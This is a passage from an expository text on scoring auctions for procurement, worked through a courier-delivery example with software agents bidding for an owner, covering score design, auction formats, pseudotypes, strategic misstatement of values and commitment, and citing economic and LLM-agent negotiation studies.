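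They also ran simulations to measure how much the extra numbers help. They drew random preferences for a buyer and random costs for five sellers, then ran an auction in which the prices of groups of terms fell from round to round. They repeated the auction with the additive score that best fitted the buyer's preferences. When the buyer's value consisted of a single group of five interacting terms, the additive version achieved about 70% of the possible surplus, while the grouped version came close to 100%.

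The additive version did much better when every term had a natural order, so that faster or longer was always preferable. It still lost significantly more surplus than the grouped version once groups contained three or more terms. Its performance also depended on whether terms were complements or substitutes. Two terms are complements if improving both is worth more than the sum of the separate improvements, like speed and the station, and substitutes if it is worth less, like reliability and a warranty. The additive version performed worse as complements grew stronger, but it performed well with all except extreme substitutes.

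Engel and Wellman think their comparison makes additive scores look better than they would in practice, because they fitted the scores to preferences they already knew completely, while a real agent would have to build its score from the owner's answers. However, randomly drawn preferences may interact more than those of someone ordering a parcel. A sensible approach is to start with an additive score, test the pairs most likely to be complements and form groups only where the answers differ by enough to matter. Engel and Wellman also suggest ignoring some interactions to keep groups small, which they consider much better than ignoring them all.

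### When one bid changes another bid's score

Some buyers award points for price instead of subtracting it from the score. This still puts a price on every other term, though less visibly. Suppose a bid earns 60 points for a price of 0 euros and none for 100 euros, plus up to 30 points for time, which fall evenly to zero over ten hours. A euro is then worth 0.6 points and an hour 3 points, so the buyer values each hour saved at 5 euros. If the buyer extends the price scale to 200 euros and keeps the same weights, a euro is worth only 0.3 points and each hour saved is valued at 10 euros.

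Letting the bids determine the scale is worse. A typical-looking formula scores each bid as 60 × lowest price ÷ the bid's own price, plus its quality points. In the table, A and B first compete alone, and then C submits a cheap bid with no quality points.

| Bid | Price | Quality points | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 88 | **70** |
| B | 80 | 30 | **90** | 67.5 |
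| C | 50 | 0 | – | 60 |

B wins without C, but A wins once C has entered, although C itself comes last and neither A nor B has changed anything. If L is the lowest price, B's lead over A in price points is

60 × L × (1/80 − 1/100) = 0.15 × L.

This is 12 points when L is 80 and 7.5 when L is 50. A's lead in quality is always 10 points, so B loses as soon as somebody bids less than about 67 euros.

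A could arrange this by asking a friendly company to submit C. That company wouldn't have to do the job, because its bid would lose. A minimum quality standard would exclude a bid as poor as C, but not one that only just meets the standard.

The formula also causes problems when everyone is honest, because suppliers can't calculate their scores in advance. Suppose A could add an extra that raises its price by 5 euros and its quality score by 2 points. The higher price lowers A's price score by about 2.3 points if the lowest bid is 80 euros and by about 1.4 points if it is 50. A therefore has to guess its rivals' prices to decide which configuration to offer.

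*Procurement Auctions with General Price-Quality Evaluation* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and Tsuruoka, 2013) calls such rules interdependent and excludes them from its theory. This category also includes rules that use the average price instead of the lowest. Fixing the exchange rate between euros and points before bidding starts solves the problem. If each euro of price deducts 0.6 points, A scores −20, B −18 and C −30, and B wins with or without C.

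### Price per point of quality

A rule can depend on a bidder's own offer alone and still not be quasilinear. The most common example divides each bidder's price by its quality points, and the lowest ratio wins. *Beyond Quasilinearity* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most public contracts in Japan use this rule, and that transport departments in several US states, including Florida and Michigan, use an equivalent one.

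A's ratio in the table above is 2.50 euros per point and B's is 2.67, so A wins whatever C does. But the ratio doesn't give quality a fixed value in money. If both suppliers cut their prices by 50 euros, the ratios become 1.25 and 1.00 and B wins, although the differences in price and quality between them are unchanged. Shifting the starting point of the quality scale can also change the winner. If the buyer gives every bid 20 extra points at the original prices, B overtakes A.

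The ratio also changes what the winner delivers. Suppose a supplier has fixed costs of 16 euros and pays another q² euros to provide q points of quality. If it wins a second-score auction, it may choose any price and quality that match the ratio of its best rival. If that ratio is s euros per point, the supplier receives s × q euros, and its profit, s × q − 16 − q², is largest when q is half of s.

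| Rival's ratio | Quality | Price | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 41 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 52 | 20 |

With weaker competition, the buyer gets more quality and pays much more for it. Under a quasilinear rule that valued each point at 10 euros, this supplier would always deliver 5 points, and competition would affect only the price.

The profits in the last column explain another result in the 2024 paper. Profit rises by 9 euros when the ratio goes from 8 to 10, and by 11 when it goes from 10 to 12. In a first-score auction, where the winner has to deliver exactly what it offered, these growing gains give suppliers a reason to ask for a higher ratio and accept a smaller chance of winning. In a second-score auction, suppliers cannot do better than bidding the ratio at which they break even, which is 8 in this example. Hanazono and colleagues prove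 that the buyer can therefore expect a lower price per point in the second-score auction, whereas the format makes no difference on average under a quasilinear rule. Their proof assumes that suppliers are risk-neutral and that each supplier's private information can be expressed as a single number.

A ratio of quality to price makes sense if the buyer wants as much quality as possible for each euro, as they might when quality measures a quantity. It is hard to justify for a single parcel, because the owner needs only one delivery, and speed is worth 12 euros to them whether the courier asks for 20 or 40.

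### Using only a ranking

Owners can't always express their preferences in money. In *Multi-Attribute Vickrey Auctions when Utility Functions are Unknown*, Máhr and de Weerdt give the example of transport customers who prefer a certain driver, perhaps because the two are friends or speak the same language. Such a customer can say which of two contracts is better, but not by how many euros. Máhr and de Weerdt therefore designed an auction that uses only the rankings of the buyer and the suppliers. When price is one of the ranked terms, the auction works as follows in the courier example.

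1. Each courier lists the contracts on which it would just break even. Y's list contains a slow delivery to the depot for 17 euros, a fast one for 32, a slow delivery to the door for 20 and a fast one for 35.
2. The buyer picks its favourite from each list: a slow delivery to the door for 20 from Y, a fast one to the depot for 26 from X and a slow one to the depot for 15 from Z.
3. The buyer ranks these three. Y wins and X comes second.
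4. The buyer lists every contract it finds exactly as good as X's offer. These are a slow delivery to the depot for 14, a fast one for 26, a slow delivery to the door for 22 and a fast one for 34.
5. Y chooses the contract it likes best from that list, a slow delivery to the door for 22.

The scoring auction with true values gives the same result. Honesty is the best strategy, as in a second-price auction, because the rivals' offers determine the list from which the winner chooses.

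In this form, however, the auction still relies on money values. A buyer who finds a fast delivery for 26 euros as good as a slow one for 14 has valued speed at 12 euros. But the method doesn't assume that speed is worth the same at every price. If the owner has a hard limit of 30 euros, for example, the agent can rank every contract that costs more than that as worse than no delivery.

When the buyer's ranking leaves out price, the auction rules need a small change. Suppose the fee is fixed at 29 euros and the buyer ranks fast delivery to the door first, followed by fast to the depot, slow to the door and slow to the depot. No courier can deliver fast to the door for 29 euros. X can offer fast delivery to the depot, while the best Y and Z can offer is slow delivery to the door. X wins, but if its contract must be exactly as good as the second-best offer, it has to make a slow delivery to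 the door, which costs it 31 euros and leaves it with a loss of 2 euros. X avoids this loss if the winner may choose any contract that the buyer ranks at least as high as the second-best offer. It then makes a fast delivery to the depot and earns 3 euros.

Even with this change, the auction can choose the wrong supplier. X creates a surplus of 26 euros, but Y could have created 28 with a slow delivery to the door. The buyer prefers X's offer by 4 euros and Y's costs are 6 euros lower, but rankings don't measure the size of these differences. Máhr and de Weerdt accept this limit and call their result "locally efficient", meaning that no other supplier has made an offer the buyer likes better, though another deal might be better for the market as a whole. They prove that the winner never ends up worse off than if it had stayed out, provided that it bids honestly and that buyer and suppliers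 want opposite things on each term.

A ranking can be enough for software agents to find good trades in direct bargaining, though the best level of detail depends on the model as well as the market. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents exchange two kinds of resources in 90 small markets. Each agent knew its own exact values. In one condition it also saw how the other agent ranked the resources, and in another it saw the other agent's exact values. Agents running on GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the possible gains with rankings and 90.8% with exact values, while agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 72.1% with rankings and 85.6% with exact values. For several models, exact values led to more counteroffers that increased one agent's gain but reduced the total.

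### How well the agent knows its owner

All these rules depend on what the owner has told the agent. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how much an agent learns from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Agents running on Claude then pitched the books, haggled and made swaps on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare each person's ranking with the agent's.

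The agents put 61% of pairs in the same order as their owners did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent with this average got about 27 right, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is a weak basis for a scoring rule, which must also specify how much better one option is than another. Taste in books may be harder to explain than a deadline, though, and an agent with access to its owner's calendar could work out some delivery preferences without asking.

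The agents traded well with the information they had. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. The researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. However, neither a better model nor better instructions can supply a preference that the owner never mentioned.

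The effect of a valuation error depends on how close the bids are. In the original courier table, the true values are 8 euros for the door and 12 for speed, and Y wins. If the agent gets one value right but puts the door below 6 euros or speed above 14, X wins instead, so an error of just over 2 euros on either term can change the result. An error about a configuration that nobody can supply cheaply may make no difference.

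Before publishing the rule, the agent can check for such errors by showing the owner pairs of complete deals with equal scores. For example, under the rule, a slow delivery to the door for 28 euros and a fast one to the depot for 32 both leave the buyer 20 euros better off. If the owner clearly prefers one, at least one number in the rule is wrong. Most people will find comparing deals easier than saying what an hour is worth, and the agent can ask about the deals that couriers are most likely to offer.

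## Choosing the winner and the payment

Once the agent has published its scoring rule, each courier decides which configuration to offer and what price to ask. If the score is value minus price, the choice of configuration does not depend on the price, and most of the theory of these auctions follows from this.

### From four costs to one number

Suppose Y has won and must give the buyer a certain score. It may charge the published value of whatever it delivers, minus that score. The table shows Y's profit from each configuration at three required scores.

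| Required score | Slow, depot | Fast, depot | Slow, door | Fast, door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 26 | −3 | −6 | 2 | −1 |

Slow delivery to the door is best in every row, because a higher required score takes the same amount off every profit. In symbols, let V(Q) be the published value of configuration Q, c(Q) the courier's cost and t the required score. The price is V(Q) − t, so the profit is

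V(Q) − t − c(Q) = [V(Q) − c(Q)] − t.

The courier can only influence the part in brackets. The largest value it can reach there is

k = max [V(Q) − c(Q)],

which Asker and Cantillon call the pseudotype and Che called the productive potential. A winning courier earns k − t. Y's four costs therefore matter only through the number 28, X's through 26 and Z's through 25. A fourth courier that could bring the parcel to the door today for 32 euros would also have a pseudotype of 28. It would compete exactly as Y does, though it would deliver something else.

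Earlier work, including Che's, had used pseudotypes to find one equilibrium. Asker and Cantillon (2008) prove that in every equilibrium, suppliers with the same pseudotype have the same chance of winning and the same expected profit. A designer can therefore analyse the auction in three steps: work out how likely each pseudotype is under the published rule, solve an ordinary auction in which bidders value the item at their pseudotypes, and turn each bid back into an offer with that score.

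The result requires a score that is linear in price. Under the price-per-point rule from the previous section, a single number is not enough to describe a supplier. For example, if one supplier's cost for q points of quality is 16 + q² euros and another's is 4 + 4q + q² euros, both break even at 8 euros per point, but their profits grow at different rates as the price per point rises above that.

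| Winner's ratio | First supplier's profit | Second supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 20 | 12 |

Suppose a bid of 10 wins 70% of the time and a bid of 12 wins 30% of the time. The first supplier expects 6.30 euros from bidding 10 and 6.00 from bidding 12, so it bids 10. The second expects 3.50 and 3.60, so it bids 12. The buyer therefore can't predict their bids just from knowing that both break even at 8. This problem disappears if suppliers' costs differ in only one respect, because the break-even ratio then identifies the supplier completely.

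The result also requires that knowing one courier's costs doesn't help predict another's. Two couriers might both have a pseudotype of 28 for different reasons. One has low costs today because the roads are clear, so its rivals probably have low costs too. The other has low costs because its driver lives next door to the buyer, which is no evidence about its rivals' costs. If they have to guess what rivals will offer, the first should expect tougher competition and make a better offer. The condition is unnecessary in auctions where the best bid doesn't depend on such guesses.

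### What the winner has to deliver

Che compared three ways of settling the deal, all of which give the job to the courier with the best score. In a first-score auction, the winner delivers exactly what it offered. In a second-score auction, it may deliver any combination of configuration and price that matches the runner-up's score. In a second-preferred-offer auction, it must match every term of the runner-up's offer. If all three couriers offer their best configuration at cost, the formats lead to the following deals.

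| Format | Y delivers | Price | Y's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-score | Slow, door | 20 | 0 | 28 |
| Second-score | Slow, door | 22 | 2 | 28 |
| Second-preferred-offer | Fast, depot | 26 | −6 | 20 |

Y would not actually bid its cost in the first format, where it could only break even, or in the third, where winning would force it to deliver on X's terms. In *Bidding in sealed-bid and English multi-attribute auctions*, David, Azoulay-Schwartz and Kraus (2005) leave the third format out of their analysis for software agents because they consider it neither fair nor realistic to make a supplier match a rival's exact terms. Another weakness is that the terms come from a courier that will never have to meet them.

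### Why honesty is safe in a second-score auction

The proof follows the one for the second-price auction. Let k be a courier's pseudotype and m the best score among its rivals. The courier's own score determines only whether it wins. If it wins, it must match the score m, and it can earn k − m by delivering its best configuration.

The courier therefore wants to win when k is above m and to lose when k is below m. It achieves both, whatever the rivals offer, by offering its best configuration at cost, which scores k. Y offers to deliver to the door tomorrow for 20 euros, which scores 28. X has the second-best score, 26, so Y receives 48 − 26 = 22 euros and earns 2. If X had offered a score of 29, it would have won, had to provide a score of 28 and lost 2 euros.

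The agent should also announce a minimum score. Without one, Y could charge any price if no other courier bid. A minimum of zero ensures that the buyer never pays more than the published value, and a higher minimum can get the buyer a better price but risks leaving it with no deal. Couriers still have no reason to lie, because the minimum acts like another rival bid that they cannot influence.

Y's presence raises total surplus from 26 to 28 euros, and its profit equals that 2-euro increase. The second-score auction is thus the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which pays each supplier according to what it adds, with the buyer's values taken as given. The case is harder when the buyer's values are private, because its own report affects what it pays. The proof also does not guarantee that bidders will find the best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, one language model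 bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while another did so in only one under the same rules.

The buyer must also be able to hold the courier to its terms. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) applies a similar rule to sellers of data, who differ in price and in how noisy their data are. The buyer multiplies each price per sample by the noise level, and the lowest result wins. If one seller asks 2 euros with a noise level of 3 and another asks 4 euros with a noise level of 2, the results are 6 and 8, so the first wins. It receives 8 ÷ 3 = 2.67 euros per sample, which makes its information exactly as expensive as its rival's. Sellers do best to state their true costs if everyone knows how noisy each seller's data are. If only the seller knows, it can gain by claiming that its data are cleaner than they are, and the proof that truthful bidding is best no longer holds.

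### How much to hold back in a first-score auction

In a first-score auction, a courier that offers its full pseudotype earns nothing, so it must offer less to make a profit. How much less depends on the competition it expects. Suppose there are three couriers, and each knows only that its rivals' pseudotypes are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30.

Suppose the two rivals each offer two thirds of their pseudotype. A courier that offers a score of b beats a rival whose pseudotype is below 1.5b, which has a probability of 1.5b ÷ 30 = b/20. It beats both with probability (b/20)², so a courier with pseudotype k expects to earn

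(k − b) × (b/20)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(k − b) = b, or b = 2k/3. Offering two thirds of the pseudotype is therefore the best response to rivals who do the same, so the three strategies form an equilibrium. Y, with a pseudotype of 28, offers a score of 18.67 and expects to earn 8.13 euros. If it offered 15, it would earn more when it won but win less often, and would expect to earn 7.31 euros. If it offered 20, it would be certain to win and would earn 8 euros.

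Y still offers slow delivery to the door, now for 48 − 18.67 = 29.33 euros. It could reach the same score by offering fast delivery to the door for 41.33 euros, but it would then earn 6.33 euros instead of 9.33 with the same chance of winning. *Optimal Design of Scoring Auction with Multidimensional Quality* (Nishimura, 2012) proves more generally that for any offer with the wrong configuration, another offer has the same score and is at least as good for the supplier whatever its rivals do. So in this format, too, suppliers put their margin only in the price, and the terms are efficient if the published values are true.

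With these three couriers, the buyer gets a score of 18.67 in the first-score auction and 26 in the second-score auction. The second-score auction does better here because X is almost as good as Y. If the pseudotypes had been 28, 10 and 5, it would have given the buyer only 10. On average, the two formats give the buyer the same score. The best of three pseudotypes drawn from 0 to 30 averages 22.5, and two thirds of that is 15. The second-best also averages 15. With n couriers, each offers (n − 1)/n of its pseudotype in the first-score auction, and the expected score in both formats is 30 × (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 10 for two couriers and about 24.5 for ten.

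Asker and Cantillon show that the buyer's average gain is the same in any two auctions that use the same scoring rule, linear in price, select the same winners and leave the weakest possible supplier with the same profit. This holds even if the buyer publishes values that differ from its true ones. David and colleagues prove a similar result for several non-price terms. They include the ascending auction, whose outcome differs only by a constant that depends on the minimum bidding step.

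This holds even if X is good at speed and Y at reaching the door, provided that X is as likely as Y to have a high or low pseudotype. If everyone knows that Y is usually the strongest, the formats give different results. Y may then hold back 6 and offer 22, while X holds back 3 and offers 23. X wins, and total surplus falls from 28 to 26. A second-score auction avoids this kind of mistake because no courier has to guess what its rivals will offer.

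### Whether bidders can trust the result

Buyers nevertheless use the first-score format most often in this type of procurement, according to *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024). One attraction is that the winner can check the payment against its own offer. In a second-score auction, Y has to trust that somebody really offered a score of 26. If Y can inspect the losing offers, it can recalculate the payment, but this doesn't prove that those offers came from real competitors.

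Cryptography helps only partly. Each bidder can first publish a scrambled version of its bid, which hides the bid but prevents later changes, and reveal the bid once all the scrambled versions are in. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) shows how an auctioneer can still cheat. In its example, a seller faces one real buyer, who values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the minimum price is 1. An honest seller earns 1. A dishonest seller plants a fake bid of 2 and reveals it only if the real bid is 2, which raises its average revenue to 1.5. The courier buyer could similarly plant bids with scores of 25, 26 and 27, wait until Y has revealed its 28, and then reveal the fake 27 to cut Y's price to 21. A large enough deposit makes this unprofitable if bidders who fail to reveal their bids forfeit it to someone other than the buyer.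 Verifying who the bidders are addresses the problem more directly.

The pay-your-bid rule in a first-score auction protects bidders from false reports about rivals, but the buyer may still be tempted to haggle afterwards. Y has asked 29.33 euros for a job that costs it 20, so the agent could return after the auction with a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 25. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) argues similarly that in ordinary first-price sales, a bidder who has offered less than its true value cannot convincingly refuse to pay a little more.

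The formats also differ when people have to judge quality. In *Uncertain Quality Evaluation in Procurement Auctions*, Sano and Tsuruoka (2026) study bidders who cannot be sure how reviewers will score their offers. In a first-score auction, they bid cautiously because luck partly decides who wins. A second-score auction still has an equilibrium in which everyone bids truthfully, and this outcome is more efficient and gives the buyer better scores, prices and quality on average. The difference matters less for deadlines and places, because a formula can score them exactly.

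The second-score format looks like the better default for software agents that can verify each other's identity, because a courier's agent can work out its bid from its own costs without modeling its rivals.

### The buyer's reason to misstate its values

The couriers have no reason to lie in a second-score auction, but the buyer may gain by publishing false values. In the next table, the agent changes only the published value of delivery to the door, whose true value is 8 euros. The last two columns use the true values.

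| Published value of the door | Scores of X, Y, Z | Winner | Price | Total surplus | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26, 28, 25 | Y | 22 | 28 | 26 |
| 7 | 26, 27, 25 | Y | 21 | 28 | 27 |
| 4 | 26, 24, 25 | X | 27 | 26 | 25 |

Publishing 7 cuts Y's advantage over X by one euro, which goes to the buyer. Publishing 4 cuts it so much that X gets the job and Z sets the price. Total surplus then falls by 2 euros, and the buyer is worse off than if it had been honest. The winner changes from Y to X at 6, but the agent doesn't know this because it can't see the couriers' costs, so it has to choose a rule that does well on average.

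Che found the best such rule for the case in which suppliers differ in one hidden respect. Suppose speed is the only open term. Delivery q hours before tomorrow's deadline is worth 12q − q² euros to the buyer and costs a courier θ euros per hour. Only the courier knows θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. Surplus is largest when the courier delivers 6 − θ/2 hours early.

The buyer also has to consider what it pays to cheaper couriers. If a courier with a cost of 1 euro per hour passes itself off as one with a cost of 2, it does the job meant for the more expensive courier and saves q euros. The buyer must leave it enough profit to make this unattractive. Every hour that the buyer asks of an expensive courier therefore raises the profits of all the cheaper ones. Che's analysis subtracts this effect from the surplus. On average, the buyer gains

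V(q) − c(q, θ) − c_θ(q, θ) × F(θ)/f(θ)

from the winner. Here c_θ is the rate at which costs rise with θ, F(θ) is the probability that a courier is cheaper than θ, and f(θ) is the density at θ. In the example, c_θ is q and F/f is θ, so the expression becomes 12q − q² − 2θq. It is largest at q = 6 − θ.

A courier with a cost of 2 euros per hour should therefore arrive 4 hours early, not 5. The cheapest possible courier should still arrive 6 hours early, because no courier can have a lower cost. To make couriers choose these times, the buyer publishes 6q − q²/2, which is half its true value. The table shows the average results in euros with two couriers.

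| Published rule | Buyer's gain | Winner's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 22.00 | 6.67 | 28.67 |
| Half the true values | 22.67 | 5.33 | 28.00 |

The factor of one half comes from the costs assumed here, but under Che's assumptions the best rule always gives quality less weight than the buyer actually does. In this example, halving the published values raises the buyer's gain by only 3%, whereas adding a third courier would raise it to 25.20 if the buyer published its true values.

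Later authors found similar distortions in other settings. David and colleagues have the buyer's agent keep its formula and change only the weights, which they consider easier for bidders to understand than Che's extra term. Zheng (2000), in *Optimal Auction in a Multidimensional World*, lets bidders differ in many hidden ways and finds that, in one class of such cases, the best rule still underrewards the non-price terms. The best auction in Zheng's model must also sometimes end without a deal, so it needs a minimum score.

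Even a buyer that wants the lowest price per point of quality can gain by publishing a different rule. Hanazono and colleagues prove this for a buyer that subtracts a small fixed amount from each price before dividing by quality. Suppose two suppliers can deliver q points of quality at costs of 16 + q² and 16 + 1.5625q² euros. Under the plain ratio, the second supplier breaks even at 10 euros per point. The first therefore wins, delivering 5 points for 50 euros. If the buyer deducts 7 euros from every price before dividing, the second supplier breaks even at 7.50 euros per point. The first then delivers 3.75 points for 35.13 euros, or 9.37 euros per point.

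Changing weights is riskier when the score depends on the lowest bid. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) considers sellers whose quality is fixed and public. A new weight on price leaves the bidders' problem essentially unchanged if the price score is linear, but not if the score compares each price with the lowest one. With such a score, if price counts for only 10 points out of 100, a seller that trails by more than 10 points in quality cannot win at any price.

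### Distortions that depend on the suppliers' costs

The best scoring rule for a buyer to publish depends on the suppliers' costs, so the buyer has to know something about those costs as well as its own preferences. Suppose that delivering to the door is more expensive for a courier when it must also deliver quickly, and vice versa. Economists call such terms cost substitutes. Nishimura (2015), in *Optimal design of scoring auctions with multidimensional quality*, shows that the buyer's best rule can add up separate points for each term if the terms are not cost substitutes, but not if they are strong ones. A buyer that publishes its true values doesn't need to know the couriers' costs, because each courier takes its own costs into account.

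The best rule also changes if suppliers have to invest in quality before they know whether they will win. Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2024), in *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design*, give experience and past performance as examples of quality that even losing bidders have to pay for. With such up-front costs, the quality the buyer should aim for falls as more bidders enter, because each has a smaller chance of recovering its investment, whereas in Che's model it does not depend on the number of bidders. The best rule may reward quality more or less strongly than the classical one.

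The buyer may even do best by treating identical suppliers differently. If suppliers have little private information, paying for several investments is wasteful and the buyer should deal with one supplier. For an intermediate amount of private information, Andreyanov and colleagues find two new formats for a pair of suppliers. In one, both must reach a minimum score and the favoured supplier gets a bonus for exceeding it. In the other, scores above a ceiling don't count and the favoured supplier pays the buyer. They stress that such payments have nothing to do with corruption, though a designer may find it hard to convince the losing bidder of this. Under a mild assumption, a buyer that treats all the suppliers it invites equally should invite either one supplier or all of them.

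### Why a false rule needs commitment

A buyer that publishes false values has an incentive to break its own rule once it has seen the offers. If the agent publishes a value of 4 euros for delivery to the door, X wins with its offer of fast delivery to the depot for 26 euros. By the buyer's true values, Y's offer of slow delivery to the door for 20 euros would leave it 28 euros better off, 2 more than X's offer, so the buyer would gain by ignoring the scores and hiring Y.

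The buyer may also want to change the terms. In the example with hours, a courier whose cost is 2 euros per hour wins by promising to arrive 4 hours early. A fifth hour would be worth 3 euros to the buyer and cost the courier 2, so both would gain. If couriers foresee such changes, they will ignore the published rule and bid according to what they think the buyer really wants, and the distortion will no longer lower the price.

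Che concludes that a buyer without the power to commit can only use its true values as the rule. All three formats then give the buyer the same gain on average. The first- and second-score auctions lead to the efficient quality, which is higher than the buyer would choose if it could commit. In the example with hours, the buyer loses 0.67 euros because it can't commit, but total surplus rises by the same amount.

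Keeping the rule secret is no substitute for committing to one because, as Zheng points out, bidders who see no rule will assume that the buyer will follow its real preferences. In *Biased Procurement Auctions*, Rezende finds that secrecy can do much more damage if the buyer can also keep bargaining after the auction.

In Rezende's model, two suppliers have secret costs, and the buyer secretly prefers one supplier's product. A buyer that can commit should count only part of this preference when it compares prices. If costs are equally likely to be anywhere in a range, it should count half, so a product worth 8 euros more would get an advantage of 4. A buyer that cannot commit runs an open auction with falling prices and then bargains with the supplier it selects. The buyer infers from each price cut that the supplier's costs are low, and uses this when they bargain. A supplier therefore cuts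 its price only when it is sure that it would otherwise lose, which it can tell only if the buyer has revealed its preference. Without that information, nobody cuts and prices stay high whatever the costs are, so full disclosure is better for this buyer.

The model also implies that an owner can be worse off when the agent learns more about what the owner wants. Suppose two couriers each have costs of 20 euros, and the owner values one courier's delivery at 48 euros and the other's at 40. If everyone knows which courier the owner prefers, that courier can charge just under 28 euros, and the owner gains about 20. If neither the agent nor the couriers know, both couriers bid down to 20 euros, the agent picks one at random, and the owner gains 24 on average. Total surplus is 4 euros lower than with full knowledge, but the owner gets all of it. Rezende proves that, without commitment, information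 about the buyer's preferences has a negative value for the buyer in this setting. The result depends on having only two suppliers that are equally likely to be the better one, so it would be unwise to keep an agent ignorant because of it.

### Related costs and costs with several dimensions

Che's rule assumes that suppliers' costs are independent of each other and differ in only one respect. Branco (1997), in *The design of multidimensional auctions*, drops the independence assumption and lets part of the cost be common to all suppliers. The buyer then needs two stages to get its best result, first selecting a supplier and then bargaining with it to adjust the quality.

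Traffic is an example of such a common cost. Suppose each courier has seen only some of the roads. No single courier knows when it bids how expensive a fast delivery will be, but the agent can use all three bids to estimate the cost better and decide whether speed is worth paying for. The drawback is that the second stage gives the buyer another chance to haggle, so the rules for adjusting the terms need to be as clear as the scoring rule.

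The second assumption fails for couriers like X, Y and Z, whose costs differ in several ways. Asker and Cantillon (2010) work out the buyer's best mechanism when each supplier has a high or low fixed cost and a high or low cost of raising quality. This mechanism depends on the exact probabilities of these costs and on the number of suppliers, and it usually can't take the form of a simple auction. The systematic bias against quality in Che's mechanism also disappears, because the buyer now gains from adjusting who wins as well as what the winner delivers.

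A scoring auction cannot reproduce this mechanism exactly because, as in the courier example, a supplier's fixed cost does not affect the quality it prefers to offer. Two suppliers with the same cost of raising quality will therefore offer the same quality, even where the buyer's best mechanism would require different levels of quality from them.

Asker and Cantillon calculated how much this matters on the scale used earlier for bargaining, where 0 is an efficient auction and 100 is the best possible mechanism. For each mix of suppliers, they varied the gap between high and low fixed costs and looked for the best scoring rule. The table shows four of their 19 main settings.

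| Mix of suppliers | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| All four cost combinations equally likely | 82.5 | 38.9 |
| 80% have one high cost and one low cost | 60.4 | 12.7 |
| 80% have two high costs or two low costs | 82.3 | 59.3 |
| 80% have a low fixed cost | 98.0 | 84.4 |

The second row shows the lowest average in the 19 settings, and the fourth shows the highest. Scoring auctions did worst when suppliers that were cheap in one respect tended to be expensive in the other, and best when fixed costs varied little, which is close to Che's case. Every setting had some gap in fixed costs at which the best scoring auction did as well as the best mechanism.

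These figures are upper limits for a real buyer, because finding the best rule requires knowing how suppliers' costs are distributed. Asker and Cantillon also tried a crude rule that discounts quality to 95% of its true value. The rule captured about 60% of the possible improvement when the discount changed which supplier won. When the discount changed only the quality delivered, the rule was not clearly better than using the true value. An agent that places hundreds of similar orders could test discounts of this size and keep the ones that work. An agent sending a single parcel has too little information to choose a discount, so publishing the true values is safer.

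## Running the rounds and handling linked jobs

Before a sealed second-score auction starts, the buyer has to publish its whole scoring rule, and every courier, even one with no chance of winning, has to work out its exact costs. With several rounds of bidding, couriers can put off some of these calculations, and in some designs they never see the buyer's rule.

### Raising the score

The simplest auction of this kind is an English auction on scores. The buyer publishes its scoring rule, and the couriers outbid each other until nobody offers a higher score. With steps of 1 euro, Z stops at a score of 25 and X at 26. Y wins with a slow delivery to the door. If Y reached 26 before X, it wins with that score and receives 22 euros; otherwise it wins with 27 and receives 21 euros. Y offers the same configuration throughout the auction and changes only its price.

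Suppose Z hasn't planned its route and knows only that its best surplus is between 20 and 25 euros. It can bid up to 20 and calculate its costs only if the score gets that far. Y can also win without exact figures. If it knows it can create a surplus of at least 27 euros, it can safely stay in until X gives up. Rounds also let couriers learn from one another. If two rivals are still bidding at a score that Z thought impossible, the roads may be clearer than Z expected. In *Models for Iterative Multiattribute Procurement Auctions*, Parkes and Kalagnanam (2005) give this as a reason auctions with rounds do better than sealed bids when suppliers' costs are related.

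David and colleagues worked out the details of such an auction for software agents. The buyer's agent announces a scoring rule, a minimum step and a closing interval, which is how long the auction stays open without a new bid. The sellers' agents then take turns bidding, and each may beat the best score by a step or match it. The buyer draws lots between equal bids. A seller should beat the best score if it can do so without a loss, match it if it can only match without a loss, and otherwise leave.

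Their model has restrictive assumptions. The buyer's value is a sum of separate values for each term, and each extra unit of quality adds less than the one before. Sellers differ only in one number, θ, which multiplies the cost of every term, so a seller that is cheap at one thing is cheap at everything, unlike X, Y and Z. If a term has a published weight w and a cost coefficient a, a seller chooses the quality q that maximizes

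w√q − θaq.

The answer is q = (w/2aθ)², so the seller needs to calculate its qualities only once.

In their example, a company rents storage space and response speed from one of three web hosts. The company publishes weights of 2 for space and 4 for speed, and the hosts' highest possible scores are 15, 7.5 and 5. With steps of 0.5, the strongest host wins at a score of 8 and charges 22, half a unit less than in a second-score auction. The next table shows the buyer's average gain under three published rules when its true weights are 3 and 5.

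| Published weights | First-score auction | English auction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 11.71 | 12.21 |
| 2 and 4 | 14.75 | 15.25 |
| 2.04 and 3.40 | 15.02 | 15.52 |

The weights in the last row are the best for the buyer in both formats. The English auction gives the buyer one step more each time because the winner has to go one step beyond the runner-up's limit. A buyer might therefore want large steps, but then the wrong seller can win the job. If the step is 3 euros and X has offered a score of 26, Y would have to offer 29 to beat it and would lose money. Y can only match the 26 and hope to win the draw. To avoid this, the step must not exceed the best seller's lead over the second-best, which the buyer does not know in advance.

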